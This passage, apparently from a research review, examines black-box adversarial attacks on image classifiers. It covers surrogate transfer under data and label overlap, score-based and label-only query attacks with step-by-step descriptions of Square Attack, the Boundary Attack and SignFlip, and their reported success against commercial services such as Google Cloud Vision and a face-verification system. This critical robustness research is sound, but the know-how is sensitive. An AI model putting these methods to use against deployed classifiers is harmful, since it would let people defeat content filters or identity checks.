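The defence probably showed a larger improvement in the 100% test because the full dataset let the attacker copy the undefended network more closely. The undefended network's accuracy then collapsed under attack, which left the defence more room to improve it. It is less likely that the defence works better against a better-informed attacker. Either way, a reader who saw only the 100% test would think better of the defence than one who saw the other four.

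### Varying the overlap directly

Richards and colleagues asked what happens when the attacker can't query the target and doesn't know how much of its data or label list the surrogate shares. In one of their examples, a hospital uses a classifier to judge patients' pain from their faces, and someone trying to obtain drugs might want to fool it. That person couldn't test anything on the system beforehand, but could collect pictures of faces and train a surrogate. Medicine has many ways of classifying pain, so the surrogate's labels probably wouldn't match the hospital's.

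To vary the overlap without changing how much data each model had, they gave each model half of the original training images and half of the classes. At 0% data overlap, the surrogate and the target get different halves of the images. At 100%, both get the same half, and the other half goes unused. On CIFAR-100, each model learns 50 of the 100 classes, and the two models can share anywhere from a couple of classes to all 50.

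They trained both models from scratch for every combination of five levels of data overlap and, on the larger datasets, five levels of label overlap. They repeated everything five times with fresh random choices and averaged the results. The surrogate always had the same architecture as the target. The attack was the ordinary iterated gradient method, run for 1,000 steps with a perturbation budget of 0.3. They measured success as the target's loss of accuracy on test images from the shared classes:

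$$\text{success} = \text{acc}(V, \mathcal{D}_O) - \text{acc}(V, A(\mathcal{D}_O))$$

In this formula $V$ is the target, $\mathcal{D}_O$ the clean test images and $A(\mathcal{D}_O)$ the same images after the attack.

If overlap simply helps the attacker, success should correlate positively with both kinds. It often didn't.

| Dataset | Correlation of success with shared data | Correlation of success with shared classes |
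|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with smaller pictures, the attack was fairly reliably more successful when the surrogate and target shared more training images. On CIFAR-10 the trend was reversed, and the attack did better with no shared images than with all of them shared. Label overlap helped most on the two small datasets and seemed to hurt on CIFAR-100.

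Richards and colleagues have no explanation for this, but the length of training may be one. They trained for 200 passes through the data on the two datasets where shared images clearly helped, but for only 10 passes on Fashion-MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. Longer training gives a network more chance to fit the peculiarities of individual images, which a surrogate trained on the same images could also learn. CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, so each image has more influence on what the network learns about its class. The experiment can't separate these possibilities from other differences between the datasets, such as network size.

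A correlation measures how regular a relation is, not how large. On Mini-ImageNet, the attack lowered the target's accuracy by 35 points when the models shared half the classes and 75% of the data in those classes. This was a larger drop than in any neighbouring condition, including those with more overlap. Results also varied more between runs when the models shared few classes, which would matter as much as the average to an attacker who gets only one attempt.

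This design holds the distribution fixed. Even at 0% overlap, both models learned from random parts of one dataset, so the shared-data correlations measure only the benefit of having the same images. An attacker who collects images elsewhere has the further disadvantage of a different distribution, which the experiment doesn't measure.

### Hiding classes from the surrogate

To make success more predictable, Richards and colleagues developed a masked version of the attack. At each step, it blanks out a random selection of the surrogate's class outputs and uses the rest to compute a small change to the image. It does this 100 times with different selections and averages the results. A change that remains after averaging should work whichever classes the target lacks, while one that depends on particular classes, such as turning a terrier into a spaniel, should mostly cancel out.

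With masking, the number of shared classes had almost no effect on attack success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, as hoped, and success fell steadily as the models shared fewer images. A single, partial run on full ImageNet showed the same general trend. The benefit of shared images on those datasets is more believable because it persists once the labels no longer interfere. This doesn't explain the reversal on CIFAR-10.

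Richards and colleagues suggest that an attacker could split their own data to imitate the worst case, with few shared classes and no shared images, then run the masked attack and treat its success rate as a lower bound. The bound holds only if the real target is at least as similar to the surrogate as the imitation target was. The attack could easily succeed less often than estimated if the real target has a different architecture or was trained on images from another source.

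The perturbation budget limits all of these results. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, a budget of 0.3 is nearly five times the common ImageNet setting of 16/255. Changes that large are plainly visible, and noise of that size can lower accuracy even without a surrogate. The attacks also used 1,000 steps. Richards and colleagues report that methods designed for better transfer made no difference at such high step counts, although their inventors had found gains with 10 to 100 steps. The correlations therefore describe a visible attack that probably overfits its surrogate, and they may not hold for a modern transfer attack at 16/255.

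They also tried adversarial training, the standard defence, in which a network trains on adversarial examples as well as clean ones. In most conditions, the adversarially trained target did worse under attack than an ordinary one, by up to 5.9 points. The harm was greatest when the models shared few classes, and it hardly depended on how many images they shared.

Richards and colleagues think that the defence overfits to attacks based on its own classes. But they hardened the surrogate as well as the target, and adversarial training may have made the surrogate a better source of transferable examples. If so, the target's losses don't prove that its own training made it more vulnerable. A test with only the target hardened would show whether it did.

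### Pictures collected from the web

Jalwana and colleagues compared an attacker who has the target's dataset with one who must build another. Their program downloaded about two million pictures from Flickr, Google and similar services by searching for the names of ImageNet's classes. For the experiments, they chose 25 mostly outdoor classes, such as tanks, koalas and police vans, and removed the irrelevant pictures, about a quarter of the total, by hand. Each class had roughly 1,000 training images.

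The attack trains a second network, a generator, which turns random noise into a perturbation. The generator learns to produce perturbations that fool a group of surrogates on many different pictures, so the attacker doesn't compute a new one for each image. The targets were three public ImageNet classifiers. Jalwana and colleagues ran the attack with surrogates trained on the downloaded pictures, and again with public ImageNet models as surrogates. The numbers are average losses of target accuracy, in percentage points:

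| Surrogates | Separate data, 14 classes | Separate data, 24 classes | Shared data, 1,000 shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Surrogates that share the target's data and labels do better in every row. Their advantage over the 24-class surrogates is 4 points for the first group, 10 for the second and 14 for the third. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge leads researchers to overestimate transfer, and the results support the direction of that claim. But the separate-data attacks still kept between 81% and 93% of the effect.

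Those gaps can't all be attributed to the shared images, because the number of classes changed as well. With the first group of surrogates, moving from 2 classes to 24 raised the loss from 33.6 points to 53.9 without any shared data. That increase is larger than any gap between the 24-class surrogates and the ImageNet ones. A surrogate trained on 1,000 classes of downloaded pictures might have closed much of the gap. The ImageNet surrogates also trained on over a million images, while the others trained on about 25,000.

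More classes didn't always help, though, since the 14-class surrogates in the bottom row did slightly better than the 24-class ones. The results were less consistent when Jalwana and colleagues swapped the roles and used ImageNet surrogates against targets trained on downloaded pictures. The first group took 33.8 points from two-class targets, 43.9 from 14-class targets and only 27.3 from 24-class ones. They take the reversed test as evidence that transfer improves when surrogate and target have similar numbers of classes, which fits the results for the four-model groups but not for the first group.

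They also conclude that two-class classifiers are more robust, since these lost 31 points of accuracy on average, while the 25-class classifiers lost 50. Part of that difference may be arithmetic, because a two-class model reduced to guessing still gets half the answers right and so has less accuracy to lose.

Downloading the pictures also relied on prior knowledge. Jalwana and colleagues searched by ImageNet class name, and the six classes they used to measure success are among the targets' classes, although ten others aren't. ImageNet's makers had also collected pictures from the web by class name, so the two collections probably have similar distributions and may share some files. This attacker lacks the exact dataset but still knows what the target classifies and where to find pictures like its training data. An attacker who had to guess both would presumably do worse, so the gaps could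 understate how much shared data helps, even though the class counts exaggerate it.

Querying the target recovered a little of the loss. In an extension of the study, the attacker blends pictures from two classes, queries the target for their labels, and trains the surrogate on the blends near the boundary. With two-class surrogates, this improved the attack by about 5 percentage points over pure transfer.

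### No classes in common

Targeted attacks should be the hardest to transfer when the surrogate and target have different labels. If the attacker wants the target to output "leopard" but the surrogate has no leopard class, the attacker can't directly compute a perturbation toward that label. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues found a way around this in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*. Like Jalwana and colleagues, they argue that transfer results are probably overoptimistic because researchers usually test within one benchmark.

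Their attacker first sends ordinary pictures from each of the surrogate's classes to the target and records the labels. If the target labels many of the cat pictures "leopard", the surrogate's "cat" class can stand in for the target's "leopard" class. The attacker then computes a perturbation that pushes an image toward "cat" on the surrogate and sends the result to the target. The first step requires some queries, but the attacker does it only once, with clean pictures, and needs only the labels.

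To test the idea, Inkawhich and colleagues made 30 broad classes, each combining five ImageNet classes, and used 15 for the surrogates and the other 15 for the targets. In one arrangement, both sides had some kinds of dog, cat and vehicle. In a harder one, the surrogates had all the dogs and the targets had all the cats and vehicles. They limited the perturbations to 16/255, much smaller than those in Richards and colleagues' study.

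The attack could reliably produce several of the target's classes in both arrangements. It depended on finding a good stand-in for each class, and most stand-ins made intuitive sense, such as beetles for spiders, or trains and boats for large vehicles. Attacks that imitated the stand-in's features in the surrogate's inner layers worked better than those that only raised the stand-in's final score.

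So shared label names matter less than whether the two models have learned similar visual features. A surrogate with no labels in common with the target can still be useful if its classes look like the target's. Richards and colleagues measure label overlap by counting shared classes, which doesn't measure this similarity. By their count, a surrogate trained on house cats and one trained only on teapots are equally unhelpful against "leopard". This may be part of why their class correlations are so uneven.

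In the 30-class experiments, the surrogate and target models shared no training images or labels, but all their images came from ImageNet. Inkawhich and colleagues also used ImageNet surrogates to attack classifiers trained on Places365, a separate dataset of scenes. Those models' training images came from different sources, although about ten classes appear in both datasets.

### Bing pictures against Google pictures

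Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, kept the labels the same and changed the source of the images. While trying to attack commercial classifiers, they had realised that they didn't know what data to train a surrogate on. The name DUMB refers to the dataset sources, model architecture and class balance that they varied.

They used three binary classification tasks: bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, and men or women. For each task they built one dataset from Bing image searches and another from Google image searches, each with 10,000 pictures after removing duplicates and errors. They trained 72 classifiers, using three architectures and four class ratios, and tried seven attacks on every pairing of classifiers within a task.

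The attacks did best when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, whether or not their training pictures came from the same search engine. When the architectures differed, most attacks did much worse, and some almost failed. An attack designed to transfer well succeeded almost every time on the men-or-women task in four of the eight combinations of matching and mismatched conditions.

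That ranking may have a weakness. Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks, which normally means starting from public weights already trained on ImageNet. If the surrogate and the target started from the same weights, then two models with the same architecture shared much of their training before either saw a Bing or Google picture. The advantage of matching architectures would then partly be due to overlapping training data.

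Their separate test of the data source compares Bing surrogates attacking Google targets with Google surrogates attacking Bing targets. Both surrogates are mismatched, so the test can show that the direction matters, but not how much better a matched surrogate would have done. The reported statistics are also puzzling. The two curves nearly coincide for cats and dogs and differ visibly for men and women, yet the paper reports a significant difference for cats and dogs.

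The class ratios had a clearer effect. When a target had trained on four times as many pictures of one class as of the other, attackers could easily make it misclassify the rare class as the common one, whatever ratio the surrogate had trained on. The reverse was very hard. Security classifiers often have this kind of imbalance because malicious examples are usually rare, and attackers want those examples to pass as harmless. The target's bias may therefore help them more than a well-matched surrogate would.

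### How much the overlap inflates success

The most direct estimate is still the gap of 4 to 14 points that Jalwana and colleagues found, on losses of 58 to 72. It applies to untargeted attacks on ordinary photographs by an attacker with several surrogates from the same architecture families as the targets. Other papers' success rates can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed ten points, because the gap more than tripled when the surrogates changed, and part of it is due to the number of classes.

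The best evidence that shared files alone help an attack comes from the masked attack on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, where success rose steadily with overlap. The CIFAR-10 results under the ordinary attack contradict this. A better test would combine the two designs, using equal numbers of classes and images as in Richards and colleagues' study, images from a truly separate source, and a modern transfer attack at 16/255.

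Richards and colleagues note that companies often publish what kind of model they use but rarely share their labelled data. If Alecci and colleagues are right that architecture matters more than the source of the images, the more useful information is also easier for a real attacker to get.

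## What the target returns: every probability, a few, or only a label

An attacker without a useful surrogate must use the target's outputs to work out which direction to perturb the input. The number of queries this takes depends heavily on what each output contains.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

With full-score access, an attacker can approximate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and watching a score. Let $F(x)$ be the score the attacker wants to change, such as the probability of "dog", and let $e_i$ be 1 at coordinate $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The two-sided finite difference is

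$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{F(x + h e_i) - F(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

for a small step $h$. Each coordinate takes two queries. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, so one full estimate takes 301,056 queries, and an iterated attack needs a new estimate after every step. Inception v3, an ImageNet network that many attack papers use as their target, takes 299×299 images, which raises the count to 536,406. ZOO avoided full estimates by working on a few coordinates at a time, but it still needed millions of queries.

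A cheaper method is to change all the pixels at once in a random direction. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this with natural evolution strategies (NES), a general technique for optimising a function without its gradient:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_i) - F(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is an image of random Gaussian noise, which $\sigma$ scales down. If adding the noise raises the score and subtracting it lowers the score, then $u_i$ points partly in a direction that increases the score, and the sum weights it according to the difference between the two scores. The attacker then runs the ordinary iterated attack with $\hat{g}$ in place of the real gradient.

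Ilyas and colleagues estimated each gradient from 50 noisy images, using 25 random directions and their opposites. In a space of 268,203 dimensions, such an estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with a cosine of about 0.01. The errors are random and differ from step to step, but the small correct part points roughly the same way each time, so it adds up over a few hundred steps. Their targeted attack on Inception v3 took a median of 11,550 queries, enough for about 230 steps. Later attacks such as Bandits add a gradient prior to make better use of each query.

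### Random search with squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient altogether. The untargeted version of their attack, for an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$, goes like this:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in each stripe by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. Within it, set the change in each colour channel to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, again at random.
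3. Query the target. Keep the new square if it reduced the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until another class overtakes the true one.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, so on a 224×224 image they are about 50 pixels wide. Except for values near black or white, every pixel value always differs from the original by the full budget, so the search only has to choose whether to add or subtract it.

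Square changes suit attacks on convolutional networks, which process an image through filters that each cover a small square patch. Among shapes of equal area, a square contains the largest number of whole patches. In a test on ResNet-50, changing squares, with one sign per colour channel, took 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for changing the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign.

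With a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image, the attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on none for ResNet-50 or VGG-16. The median query count was 24 for Inception v3, 11 for ResNet-50 and 1 for VGG-16, so the opening stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images, before the attacker had learned anything from the target's answers. Suya and colleagues likewise found that the attack's first query fooled Inception v3 on about 35% of images, and for those images it makes no difference what the target returns.

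Targeted attacks depend much more on the model's answers than untargeted ones do. When Andriushchenko and colleagues chose a random target class for each image, their attack on Inception v3 still succeeded on every image, but the median number of queries rose from 24 to 2,859.

### What one answer reveals

Suppose that a classifier gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of "dog" and a 0.00002 probability of "teapot". The attacker makes a small change, and the probabilities move to 0.88 and 0.00003. What the attacker learns depends on the type of access and on the goal:

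| Answer | Goal: any label but "dog" | Goal: "teapot" |
|---|---|---|
| Every probability | "dog" fell by 0.02 | "teapot" rose by 0.00001 |
| Top five probabilities | "dog" fell by 0.02 | nothing about "teapot", which isn't listed |
| Label only | nothing, the label is still "dog" | nothing |

In an untargeted attack, the true class stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds, so the attacker can measure progress from the top-1 score alone. Suya and colleagues conclude that most full-score untargeted attacks work directly with top-k access, so the other 995 or so probabilities give the attacker little extra help.

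Targeted attacks are different. For these, Andriushchenko and colleagues minimise a loss that includes every class's raw score $z_i$:

$$L = -z_t + \log \sum_i e^{z_i} = -\log p_t$$

They had first tried the gap between the target class $t$ and its strongest rival, but this used more queries. They suspect that the strongest rival kept changing, which made successive changes to the image cancel out. The right-hand side of the formula shows that an attacker who receives probabilities needs only $p_t$. A top-k answer rarely includes $p_t$ at the start, because a randomly chosen ImageNet class is hardly ever among the top five for an unrelated picture.

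Scores can also be uninformative when the target returns all of them. Defensive distillation, an early defence, uses training that pushes a network's probabilities close to 0 or 1. If the target returns "dog, 1.000" both before and after a change to the input, the attacker learns no more than from the label alone.

### Attacking with labels alone

When the target returns only a label, every small change to a clean photograph of a dog still returns "dog", so a step-by-step search has no way to determine which changes bring the image closer to a wrong label. Labels become informative only near the decision boundary, where a small change can switch the answer. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an image that already has a wrong label and work back toward the photograph.

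Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first effective attack of this kind on ImageNet networks, the Boundary Attack:

1. Start from an image the target doesn't label "dog". Random noise will usually do for an untargeted attack. A targeted attack starts from a picture of the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the dog photograph.
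3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step toward the photograph and query again.
4. Undo any step that crosses back over the boundary, then repeat.

The attacker adjusts the length of the sideways steps according to the share that stay on the wrong side. Over short distances the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of the steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to be treated as flat, and the attacker shortens them.

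The Boundary Attack reverses the usual order by starting with a wrongly labeled image and then making it look more like the original. If it stops early, the image has a wrong label but may not look like the original, whereas a score-based attack that stops early leaves an image that looks right but still gets the correct label. A label-only attack is counted as a failure when its image is still outside the perturbation budget at the query limit, so its success rate is especially sensitive to both limits.

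On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge. The final perturbations were about as small as those from the best white-box attacks, so the lack of scores increased the number of queries but hardly affected the size of the perturbations. An attacker may not need to run the attack until it converges. In one targeted example, the attack started from an image of a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, the image looked to a person like the original cat, with no trace of the Dalmatian, but the network still labelled it "Dalmatian".

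Brendel and colleagues also argue that defenses can distort scores more easily than labels. They attacked networks protected by defensive distillation, on which the one-step gradient attack failed completely. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack needed only slightly larger perturbations than on an ordinary network (a median squared size of 0.0042 per pixel value instead of 0.0036). On CIFAR-10, the squared size more than doubled but stayed tiny.

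Much of the later work reduces the number of queries needed to compare directions. Suppose the boundary is 0.04 away from the photograph in direction A and 0.06 away in direction B. Direction A is better, but finding both distances by repeated halving might take 20 queries. *ADBA* (2024) tests both directions at one distance, say 0.05. If only A changes the label, the attacker knows after two queries that A is better, without having located either boundary exactly.

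Chen, Zhang and colleagues designed the SignFlip attack for L-infinity budgets in *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip*. In each round, the attacker first adds a little noise and shrinks the largest allowed change, then reverses the sign of the change at a few randomly chosen pixel values, about one in a thousand at first. After each of these two steps, the attacker queries the target once and keeps the result if the label is still wrong.

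The sign flips in the second step let the attacker try other sign patterns without bringing the image closer to the original. Patterns that keep the image adversarial tend to let the attacker shrink the perturbation further. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 99.4% with the flips and 0.2% without them. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the method depends on a good starting image and may do less well when the perturbation budget uses another norm.

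### Three restricted settings

Ilyas and colleagues accepted the common definition of black-box access, in which the attacker can send any input and receive every class probability, but they argued that real systems usually offer less. They described three more limited settings, each with a commercial example:

- In the **query-limited** setting, the target returns every probability, but queries are scarce. Clarifai's detector for indecent images charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400.
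- In the **partial-information** setting, the target returns scores for only the top $k$ classes. Google Cloud Vision, an image-labelling service, returned up to ten labels, with scores that didn't add up to one.
- In the **label-only** setting, the target returns one or more labels, in order, without scores. Google Photos tagged users' pictures this way.

Their partial-information attack gets around the problem of the missing target class by starting from a picture of that class. To turn a skiing photograph into a "dog", the attacker starts with a dog picture, so "dog" is in the answer from the first query. The attacker then alternates between two steps:

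1. Use NES to find a change that raises the score for "dog".
2. Move the picture closer to the skiing photograph, by as much as possible without "dog" dropping out of the top $k$.

In the ImageNet tests, the picture could at first differ from the original by up to 0.5 per pixel value, half the full range. The attack gradually reduced this limit to 0.05.

The label-only version also uses NES, but replaces the missing score with a count. The attacker makes 50 copies of the current picture, adds faint random noise to each, queries them all, and counts how many are labeled as the target class, such as "dog". If 40 of the 50 copies are still labeled "dog", the picture is probably further inside the "dog" region than one that scores 30.

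"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" reports targeted attacks on Inception v3, with random target classes, in three settings. The attacker gets every class probability in the first, only the top class and its probability in the second, and only the top class in the third. The experiments used 1,000 images for the first two settings and 100 for the third.

| Setting | Success rate | Median queries |
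|---|---|---|
| Query-limited, every probability | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Partial information, top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label-only, top label | 90% | 2.7 million |

The median number of queries rose about fourfold when the target returned only the top probability, and another 54-fold, to 2.7 million, when it returned only a label. Nearly all of the second increase comes from the attack's design, since it uses 50 queries to replace each missing score. A better way of using labels could need far fewer queries.

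Ilyas and colleagues also tried the partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision. The service had several thousand labels but no public list of them, and the number of labels it returned varied from picture to picture. They started with a photograph of a dog and altered it to look like one of skiers, which the service had labelled "skiing" and "ski". The final picture looked like the skiers, but its top label was "dog", with a score of 91%. The service still returned "snow", at 84%, and "winter".

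This was the first targeted attack on the service, and it showed that such an attack could work with only a short list of unexplained scores. But the demonstration used a single picture and a budget of 0.1, twice the budget in the ImageNet tests, so it provides little evidence of how often the attack would succeed on other pictures.

### When extra information didn't help

In 2023, Suya and colleagues tried to improve on the 2018 top-k attack by Ilyas and colleagues. They adapted Square Attack to start from a picture of the target class and move toward the original. The 2018 attack uses a fixed threshold on the loss to determine when to shrink the perturbation. This worked badly with Square Attack, so Suya and colleagues used a threshold that halves after ten unsuccessful rounds in a row.

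The test used targeted attacks limited to 100,000 queries, and the target returned only its top label and that label's score. The adapted attack did much better than the 2018 method as the number of queries grew. But SignFlip, which doesn't use the score, beat the adapted attack at most query counts.

More information can't make an attacker's position worse, because anyone who receives a score can ignore it and run SignFlip. The result therefore shows that the top-k methods are immature, which is also how Suya and colleagues interpret it. It also makes top-k success rates hard to interpret, because a low rate may reflect the weakness of the attack more than the safety of returning only a few scores.

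Published results for targeted attacks on Inception v3 show how much the method matters:

| Attack | What it uses | Budget | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | every probability | 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Square Attack | every score | 0.05 | 100% | 2,859 |
| NES, partial information | top label and its probability | 0.05 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| NES, label-only | top label | 0.05 | 90% | 2.7 million |
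| SignFlip | top label | 0.031 | 95.8% | 32,210 |

The papers used different images and query limits, so small differences between their results mean little. But SignFlip used fewer queries than the 2018 partial-information attack, even though it had less information and a tighter perturbation budget. The NES attacks needed over 200 times as many queries with label-only access as with full-score access. SignFlip, which sees only labels, needed about 11 times as many as Square Attack, which sees full scores, partly because SignFlip's budget was tighter. *RayS* (2020), which presents another label-only attack, says earlier label-only attacks did badly under L-infinity budgets because nobody had optimised them for that norm.

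The gap is still large at lower query limits. Suya and colleagues report that at 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeds about 20% of the time, while full-score attacks almost always succeed. These figures seem to be for targeted attacks, because the discussion follows their targeted test and other results suggest the same, but the paper doesn't restate the setting beside them.

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, targeted SignFlip attacks on four ImageNet networks had median query counts between 15,008 and 32,210, so a 20% success rate at 10,000 queries is plausible. Untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, had medians between 636 and 2,602 and success rates above 90%, so their success rate at 10,000 queries would be far higher. The 20% figure therefore shouldn't stand for label-only attacks in general.

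In the same discussion, Suya and colleagues report a success rate of over 30% for their adapted top-k attack. If that figure is also for 10,000 queries, the score helped early on, and SignFlip overtook the adapted attack later.

### Where full scores are realistic

The objection that real services don't return every score is weakest for classifiers with few classes. With two classes, one probability is enough to work out the other, because they sum to one. The Clarifai detector that Ilyas and colleagues used to illustrate expensive queries had two classes, so it was also a commercial service with full-score access. Suya and colleagues give models in secure enclaves as another example of such access.

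Audits are the other good case for using full scores. A tester working for the model's owner can have any output, and wants to find weaknesses rather than imitate an outsider. Such a tester could also run white-box attacks, but gradient masking can make their results misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained to resist L-infinity changes, but limited the perturbation's overall (L2) size to 2.5. A standard white-box attack with 100 random restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. An auditor who relied on the white-box result would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness, and that finding holds even though few outsiders get full scores.

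For general image-labelling services, the objection is much stronger. According to Google's reference, Cloud Vision lets the caller set a maximum number of results for each type of detection, and another version of the reference describes these as the top-scoring results. This is top-$k$ access, with the caller choosing an upper limit on $k$. A sample answer in PixelBin's *Google Vision DetectLabels* lists "hair", "face", "joint", "skin" and "lip" for one picture, with scores from 0.97 to 0.98. The scores add up to almost 4.9, so they aren't shares of a single probability.

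Scoring each label separately changes the attacker's task. In an ImageNet classifier, raising the probability of "dog" lowers the total for the other classes. A service that scores labels separately can give both "dog" and "snow" high scores, as the skiing picture showed. To remove a label, an attacker has to lower its score until it drops off the list, and can see the score until then. Adding a label presents the same problem as in the 2018 attack, because the attacker can't see the label's score until it appears on the list.

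Brendel and colleagues go further and call scores "rarely accessible" in real applications. That fits an autonomous car better than a web service. The two Clarifai models they attacked returned a score for each brand or celebrity identified, which the researchers withheld from their attack. Chen and colleagues similarly converted the similarity score from a face-verification service run by the Chinese company Tencent to "same person" or "different person", using a cut-off of 70. SignFlip still succeeded on nine of ten pairs of faces, with at most 5,000 queries per pair and a budget of 16/255.

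An attacker who ignores an available score has a harder task, so a label-only success on these services is good evidence that an attacker with the score could succeed too. But a targeted attack that needed every ImageNet probability may be unable to start on a service that returns ten labels, so its success rate shouldn't be quoted as a measure of the danger to such services.

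## Gradient directions borrowed from public models

An attacker with full-score access can estimate the target's gradient by testing random directions, but almost all of them provide very little information. A gradient prior is a guess about the gradient's direction, made before using queries to estimate it. The attacker tests the guessed direction first, or biases the random directions toward it, and uses the target's scores to correct the guess.

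*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives the main reason to use a prior. It proves that NES, the attack that averages over random noise, is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient. An attacker who wants to use far fewer queries therefore needs some prior knowledge, either about images in general or about the target.

### Where the guess comes from

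Some priors are general assumptions about images. Bandits, the attack in *Prior Convictions*, uses two. The tile prior is that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, so the attacker estimates one value per tile instead of one per pixel. For an Inception v3 image, a 50×50 grid of tiles reduces the number of values to estimate from 268,203 to 7,500. The time prior is that the gradient changes little between steps, so the attacker keeps the last estimate and corrects it. Ilyas and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the gradients at successive steps.

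With an L-infinity budget and at most 10,000 queries, NES failed to fool Inception v3 on 22.2% of images. Adding the time prior reduced the failure rate to 11.6%, and using both priors reduced it to 4.6%. On the images where NES succeeded, the average number of queries fell from 1,735 to 1,214 with the time prior and to 703 with both.

Neither prior adds information about the particular target. The tile prior would work equally well on any classifier of photographs, and the time prior reuses what the target has already returned. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) describes the two as essentially downsampling and momentum, both standard tricks.

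Other priors come from a pretrained surrogate. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient at the current image and hopes that the target's gradient points roughly the same way. How much this reveals about the target depends on the surrogate's training. An attacker who uses an ImageNet surrogate against an ImageNet target is drawing on the target's training data and label list.

A more elaborate approach is to train an extra network on the surrogates, which carries over whatever they share with the target. *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2020) trains a general-purpose substitute on the query records of attacks on many different networks, so that it can learn to imitate a new target from a few answers. This is called meta-learning. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues,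 2020) trains a generator that proposes perturbations likely to fool the surrogates on a given picture. The attack then keeps most of the generator fixed and uses the target's answers to adjust the rest.

AdvFlow is a borderline case. It needs no surrogate classifier because it searches with a generator trained only on clean images, but the attacker still needs suitable images to train that generator. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) notes that many attacks with priors still depend on either a surrogate that transfers well or extra training like AdvFlow's.

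General assumptions can help an attack more than a surrogate model's gradient. *Guessing Smart* (2018) added three priors to a label-only attack: smooth, cloud-like noise in place of pixel noise, a mask that concentrates the changes on part of the picture, and a surrogate's gradient. The smooth noise helped most and the surrogate least, probably because the surrogate was weak.

### What a poor guess is worth

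A surrogate's gradient can be useful even when it is nearly perpendicular to the target's. Let $g$ be the target's gradient in $d$ dimensions, scaled to length 1. The squared components of $g$ along any $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1. If the axes are random, none is favoured, so each accounts for $1/d$ of the squared length on average, and $q$ of them account for $q/d$.

A surrogate gradient whose cosine with $g$ is 0.1 points about 84 degrees away from it, and captures $0.1^2 = 0.01$ of the squared length. For a 224×224 colour image, $d$ is 150,528, and the number of random directions needed to capture as much is

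$$q = 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 1{,}505$$

Testing 1,505 random directions takes at least 1,505 queries, whereas using the surrogate's gradient takes none. Because the cosine is squared, doubling the surrogate's alignment quadruples the number of random directions needed to match it.

An estimate this rough can be enough for an attack. Ilyas and colleagues gave a one-step attack the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. About 60% of the signs were right, compared with 50% by chance, and the attack fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images with a budget of 0.05.

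The calculation makes the surrogate look better than it is, for several reasons:

- It assumes that the attacker knows whether to follow the surrogate's gradient or its opposite. Checking takes a query or two.
- It compares the surrogate with completely random directions, which a sensible attacker wouldn't use. Suppose that a 50×50 grid of tiles kept a quarter of the gradient's squared length. Then 300 random tiled directions would capture 1% of it, because $300 \times 0.25 / 7{,}500 = 0.01$, and the surrogate would be worth 300 directions instead of 1,505.
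- It covers a single step. Random errors mostly cancel over many steps, but a surrogate's errors may repeat, using up the perturbation budget without changing the target's scores.
- It treats the loss as exactly linear near the picture and the returned scores as exact. Rounded scores would hurt the random directions more, since each one changes the loss so little.

The cosine of 0.1 is also only an illustration. The real value depends on the two models and the picture, and the attacker can't know it without querying.

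### P-RGF: how far to trust the surrogate

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, worked out how much weight the surrogate should get. Their attack, P-RGF, tests directions that are part surrogate and part random:

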